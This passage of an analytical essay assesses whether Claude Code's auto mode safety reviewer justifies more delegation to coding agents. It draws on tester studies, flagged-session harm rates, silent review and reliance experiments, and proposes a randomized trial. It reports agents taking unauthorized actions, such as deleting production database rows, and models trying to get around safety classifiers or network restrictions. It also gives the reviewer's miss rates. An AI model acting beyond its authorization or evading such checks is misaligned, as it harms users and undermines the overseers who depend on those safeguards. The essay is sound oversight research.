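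They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A tester who checked the work in addition to auto mode would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. If harmful attempts occur in 1% of tasks and a review costs $2, as in the earlier calculation, auto mode would raise the largest stake worth leaving unreviewed from about $1,500 to about $35,000. That would justify a large increase in delegation for people who review like these testers.

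Many users may review better than that, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and little reason to expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players caught about two thirds of the threats across more than 40,000 runs. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. In real work, danger is probably rare, as it was in the study, but people probably care about the result more as the game's players did.

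The testers' catch rate also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though some of the drop could be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth request.

The study supports replacing tired or inattentive review with auto mode, at least for clearly dangerous commands. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so users could hand over work containing nearly eight times as many dangerous commands, of the same severity, before total harm returned to its old level. The study did not measure whether people take on riskier work once they have auto mode, or whether they would stay below that limit, because the testers did not choose how risky their work was.

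### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity, a range that includes deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

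These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 60 of which contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 952 manual sessions and 2,500 auto sessions, including all 60 harmful ones in each mode, the published rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

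Users also chose their mode. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause production-level harm, however carefully users review it. Other differences may make manual mode look safer. Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, so an auto mode session may contain many more actions, each of which could do harm.

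*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who give agents more autonomy also approve actions more carefully, so it is hard to guess how users differ.

The models also differed, because manual sessions could run on older models that auto mode doesn't support. Suppose half of the flagged manual sessions ran on older models, with serious harm in 10.2% of them, and half ran on newer models, with serious harm in 2.4%. The manual average would then be 6.3% even if auto mode had no effect. With this split, the older models' harm rate would have to be over four times the newer models' rate to explain the whole gap. That seems like a large difference, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap. Anthropic could check this by comparing manual and auto mode sessions on the same model version.

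The comparison is some evidence that auto mode isn't making things worse for its users, but it can't support a claim that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

Public reports of harm are even harder to interpret, because they don't include the number of sessions in which harm could have happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had switched off approval requests. That share alone doesn't show that working without approval is riskier, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The two figures cover different products and people, so their similarity doesn't show that bypass mode is safe either.

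### Harm on the tasks people stopped reviewing

Trust is misplaced when skipping a review adds more harm than the review costs. To apply this test to usage data, an analyst has to look at the tasks that people used to review and now don't. An average over all tasks can improve while those tasks get worse, as in this invented example, where a safeguard stops half of all harmful actions:

| Tasks each week | Harmful outcomes before | Harmful outcomes after |
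|---|---|---|
| 9,000 routine tasks, never reviewed | 90 | 45 |
| 1,000 consequential tasks, no longer reviewed | 4 | 5 |
| All tasks | 94 (0.94%) | 50 (0.50%) |

The average rate of harm falls by almost half. But if each accident on a consequential task costs $5,000, the one extra accident adds $5 per task, more than the $2 cost of the review that would have prevented it. Users would do better to keep auto mode for routine work and continue reviewing consequential tasks.

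The analyst could group tasks by type, such as deployments and database changes, and find the types where review fell after the release. Harm on those tasks before the release shows how well review worked. For work that people previously did by hand, the analyst should compare the agents' harm with the accidents people caused.

Analysts also need to measure the stakes of each task, because people don't always do the high-stakes ones themselves. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), participants could manage records through a chat assistant or by hand. They used the assistant somewhat more for deleting records than for updating them, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

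An analyst would need about 70,000 tasks in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 4 versus 5 accidents per 1,000 tasks. Counting near misses or weighting accidents by severity would make such a difference easier to detect.

The safeguard's average catch rate can't show whether the added trust is warranted, because the rate may be much lower on the tasks in question. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that left the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 17% in Anthropic's set of real cases. Over a third of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode's classifier never sees. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of those the user hadn't authorised.

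Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since they published in April. But if auto mode encourages people to hand over loosely described clean-up jobs, those jobs may resemble these requests more than the testers' obvious cases. If people still caught 13.6% of the dangerous actions and auto mode caught only 19%, the number of dangerous actions could rise by only about 7% before total harm returned to its old level, instead of nearly eightfold.

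The test is harder still when a new model arrives at the same time, because its improvement can hide the harm from dropping reviews. Suppose the bundled release in the example above also halves how often the agent attempts harm. Accidents on consequential tasks then fall from 4 per 1,000 with the old model and review to 2.5 with the new model and no review. With the new model and continued review, they would have fallen to 2. Dropping the reviews therefore adds half an accident per 1,000 tasks, which costs $2.50 per task, still more than the review. To make this comparison, the analyst needs to know how often each model attempts harm before any safeguard is applied.

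### Scoring actions without blocking them

Silent review can supply that figure. The company runs the automatic reviewer on the agent's actions and records which ones it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. It can do this for people in manual or bypass mode without removing any protection they have. The share of actions the reviewer would have blocked then measures each model's behaviour, whichever permission mode the user chose.

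The raw share still needs correcting, because most actions are harmless and even a few false alarms can outnumber the real ones. Let r be the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the reviewer flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged share = cr + f(1 − r), so r = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

Anthropic found that the first version of auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If silent review with those error rates flagged 0.6% of the old model's actions and 0.5% of the new model's, the flag rate would have fallen by a sixth, but the true rate of overeager actions, r, would have halved, from about 0.24% to 0.12%. This result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If f were 0.45% instead of 0.4%, r would have fallen by two thirds.

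Counts of blocked actions have a similar problem. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of including at least one block. The blocks may well have been useful, but false alarms alone could produce a similar figure.

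OpenAI has done something close to silent review. Trębacz and colleagues replayed requests that users had approved in internal Codex sessions in March 2026, before Auto-review's public release, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% could be false alarms or mistakes by the users. Because the replay covered only requests that people had approved, it couldn't measure how many bad requests Auto-review would miss. The researchers used synthetic cases to measure that, and Auto-review stopped 90.3% of those in which the agent went too far on its own initiative.

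The replay tested the reviewer and didn't compare agent models. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic, which scores transcripts afterwards, comes closer to measuring a rate for each model. It found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 gets around restrictions about as often as Mythos 5. The 0.01% figure is an upper limit and too coarse to use in the calculation, but the same system could produce exact counts.

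A fair comparison between models requires keeping the reviewer the same, including the model it runs on. The tasks must also be similar, which means comparing within kinds of task or replaying a fixed set. A replay of old sessions should stop at the first action the reviewer would have blocked, because a real block would have changed what the agent did next.

### What experiments on reliance have varied

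Silent review shows what agents do but not how people respond to a safeguard, which psychologists and computer scientists study in experiments on reliance. A few recent experiments vary how reliable the AI is separately from how reassuring it looks, though mostly outside real agent products.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each do six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct and passed the automatic checks, faulty but passed them, or faulty and failed them. People readily noticed the faults when the checks failed. When faulty code passed the checks, they fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

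The passing checks resemble a reviewer that raises no objection, and they reassured participants who had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. The experiment left out a fourth combination, correct code that fails its checks, which would have shown how people respond to false alarms. In the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out, participants fixed 51% of the hidden faults, up from 28%. Practice may explain part of this gain.

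People may read the absence of a warning in the same way. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that warns about risky chatbot answers, one participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This is an example of risk compensation, but a single remark doesn't show how common it is.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) comes closer to varying the AI's accuracy and the presentation of its predictions independently. Across 6,400 trials, people saw AI predictions either alone or with one of three styles of explanation. Each trial used one of two datasets, and the AI was more accurate on one than the other. Both the presentation and the dataset changed how often people followed the AI, but the presentation had no detectable effect on how often people were right. The datasets also differed in subject, so the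 study doesn't completely isolate the effect of accuracy.

Other experiments changed only what people were told. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), as summarised in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), found that a model's stated and observed accuracy both substantially influenced trust, while the confidence shown with each prediction mattered little. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people who believed that AI was supporting their computer mouse expected to do better, but their measured performance was no different. Announcing a safeguard could likewise raise expectations before anyone has experienced it.

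*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest experiment to a test of an agent safeguard. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve each action. A second had an automatic reviewer that allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. A third wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the agent could take, had to ask about or could never take.

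The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and the group with the reviewer blocked 53.9%. Both groups had to decide on all 7 actions themselves, so the reviewer's own misses can't explain the gap. People might relax when something else is also checking, even when that reviewer has just referred the action to them. But the 5.7-point gap could easily be chance, since Yan's other comparisons have margins of error of 11 or 12 points.

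The group that wrote rules blocked 20 points less than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8 to 32). Most of their rules required the agent to ask, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Writing the rules may have made people feel that the risk was under control. This comparison is somewhat less reliable because Yan recruited part of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. All three groups supervised a fixed list of actions, so, like Anthropic's testers, they could not respond to better protection by giving the agent riskier work.

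### The missing experiment

No published experiment varies an agent's model and its safeguard and then lets people choose what to delegate. The design is not complicated. A company would pick two model versions that both support the safeguard, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with auto mode, and assign users at random to one of four groups:

| | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
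| New model | C | D |

If each letter stands for average delegation in that group, the safeguard's effect is B − A under the old model and D − C under the new one. The interaction, (D − C) − (B − A), is the difference between those two effects. The new model's effect without the safeguard is C − A. The Munich taxi trial isolated the effect of brakes alone, while random assignment to these four groups isolates the effects of both the model and the safeguard, because holidays, publicity and users' habits affect all four groups equally, apart from chance.

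Unlike manual mode, auto mode has a reviewer and doesn't ask for approval. Comparing auto mode with bypass mode would isolate the reviewer's effect, because neither asks for approval. Assigning real customers to bypass mode would be irresponsible, but researchers could run the comparison in a test environment like the one Anthropic's testers used.

A fifth group would show whether people respond to the safeguard itself or to what they hear about it. Like group D, this group would have the new model and auto mode, but it would receive a different description of the reviewer. The company could use two true statements, telling group D that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in one study and the fifth group that it missed 81% of unauthorised actions in another. If delegation differs a lot between these groups, trust depends heavily on the company's choice of message, since the protection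 is identical. If it hardly differs, users are probably relying on their own experience or not thinking about the reviewer at all.

Auto mode removes approval requests by design, so the company should measure delegation by the tasks people choose to hand over, including consequential ones they used to do themselves. The experiment should also run for longer than six weeks, because Cursor's users were slow to move on to harder work after a new model came out. Colleagues who share code can affect one another, so assigning whole teams would be safer than assigning individuals.

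The experiment should use the same product version in every group, because an older release may lack some of auto mode's newer protections. This may take some work. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a benchmark whose researchers had to test Opus 5 in a newer version of Claude Code than the other Claude models, because requests to Opus 5 failed in the older one. The version may not affect task success much. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Opus 5 completed 34 of 45 difficult tasks in a Claude Code release a year older than the standard one, within one task of its normal result.

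Delegation is fairly easy to measure with enough precision. Suppose the share of sessions in which the agent works alone has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between users. With 1,000 independently assigned users in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard effect of about 4 points under either model, or a difference of about 5 points between the safeguard's effects under the two models. Assigning whole teams instead of individual users would require more people to reach the same precision.

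Harm is much rarer, and a company can't wait for thousands of accidents. It could use silent review to estimate how often the agent attempts harm in each group. It could also show users an occasional harmless test request, as in the study of 1,053 testers, to learn how well they still review. Combined with a record of which tasks each group leaves unreviewed and how much is at stake in them, these measurements would be enough to estimate whether the harm from accidents due to the extra delegation outweighs the reviewing effort it saves.
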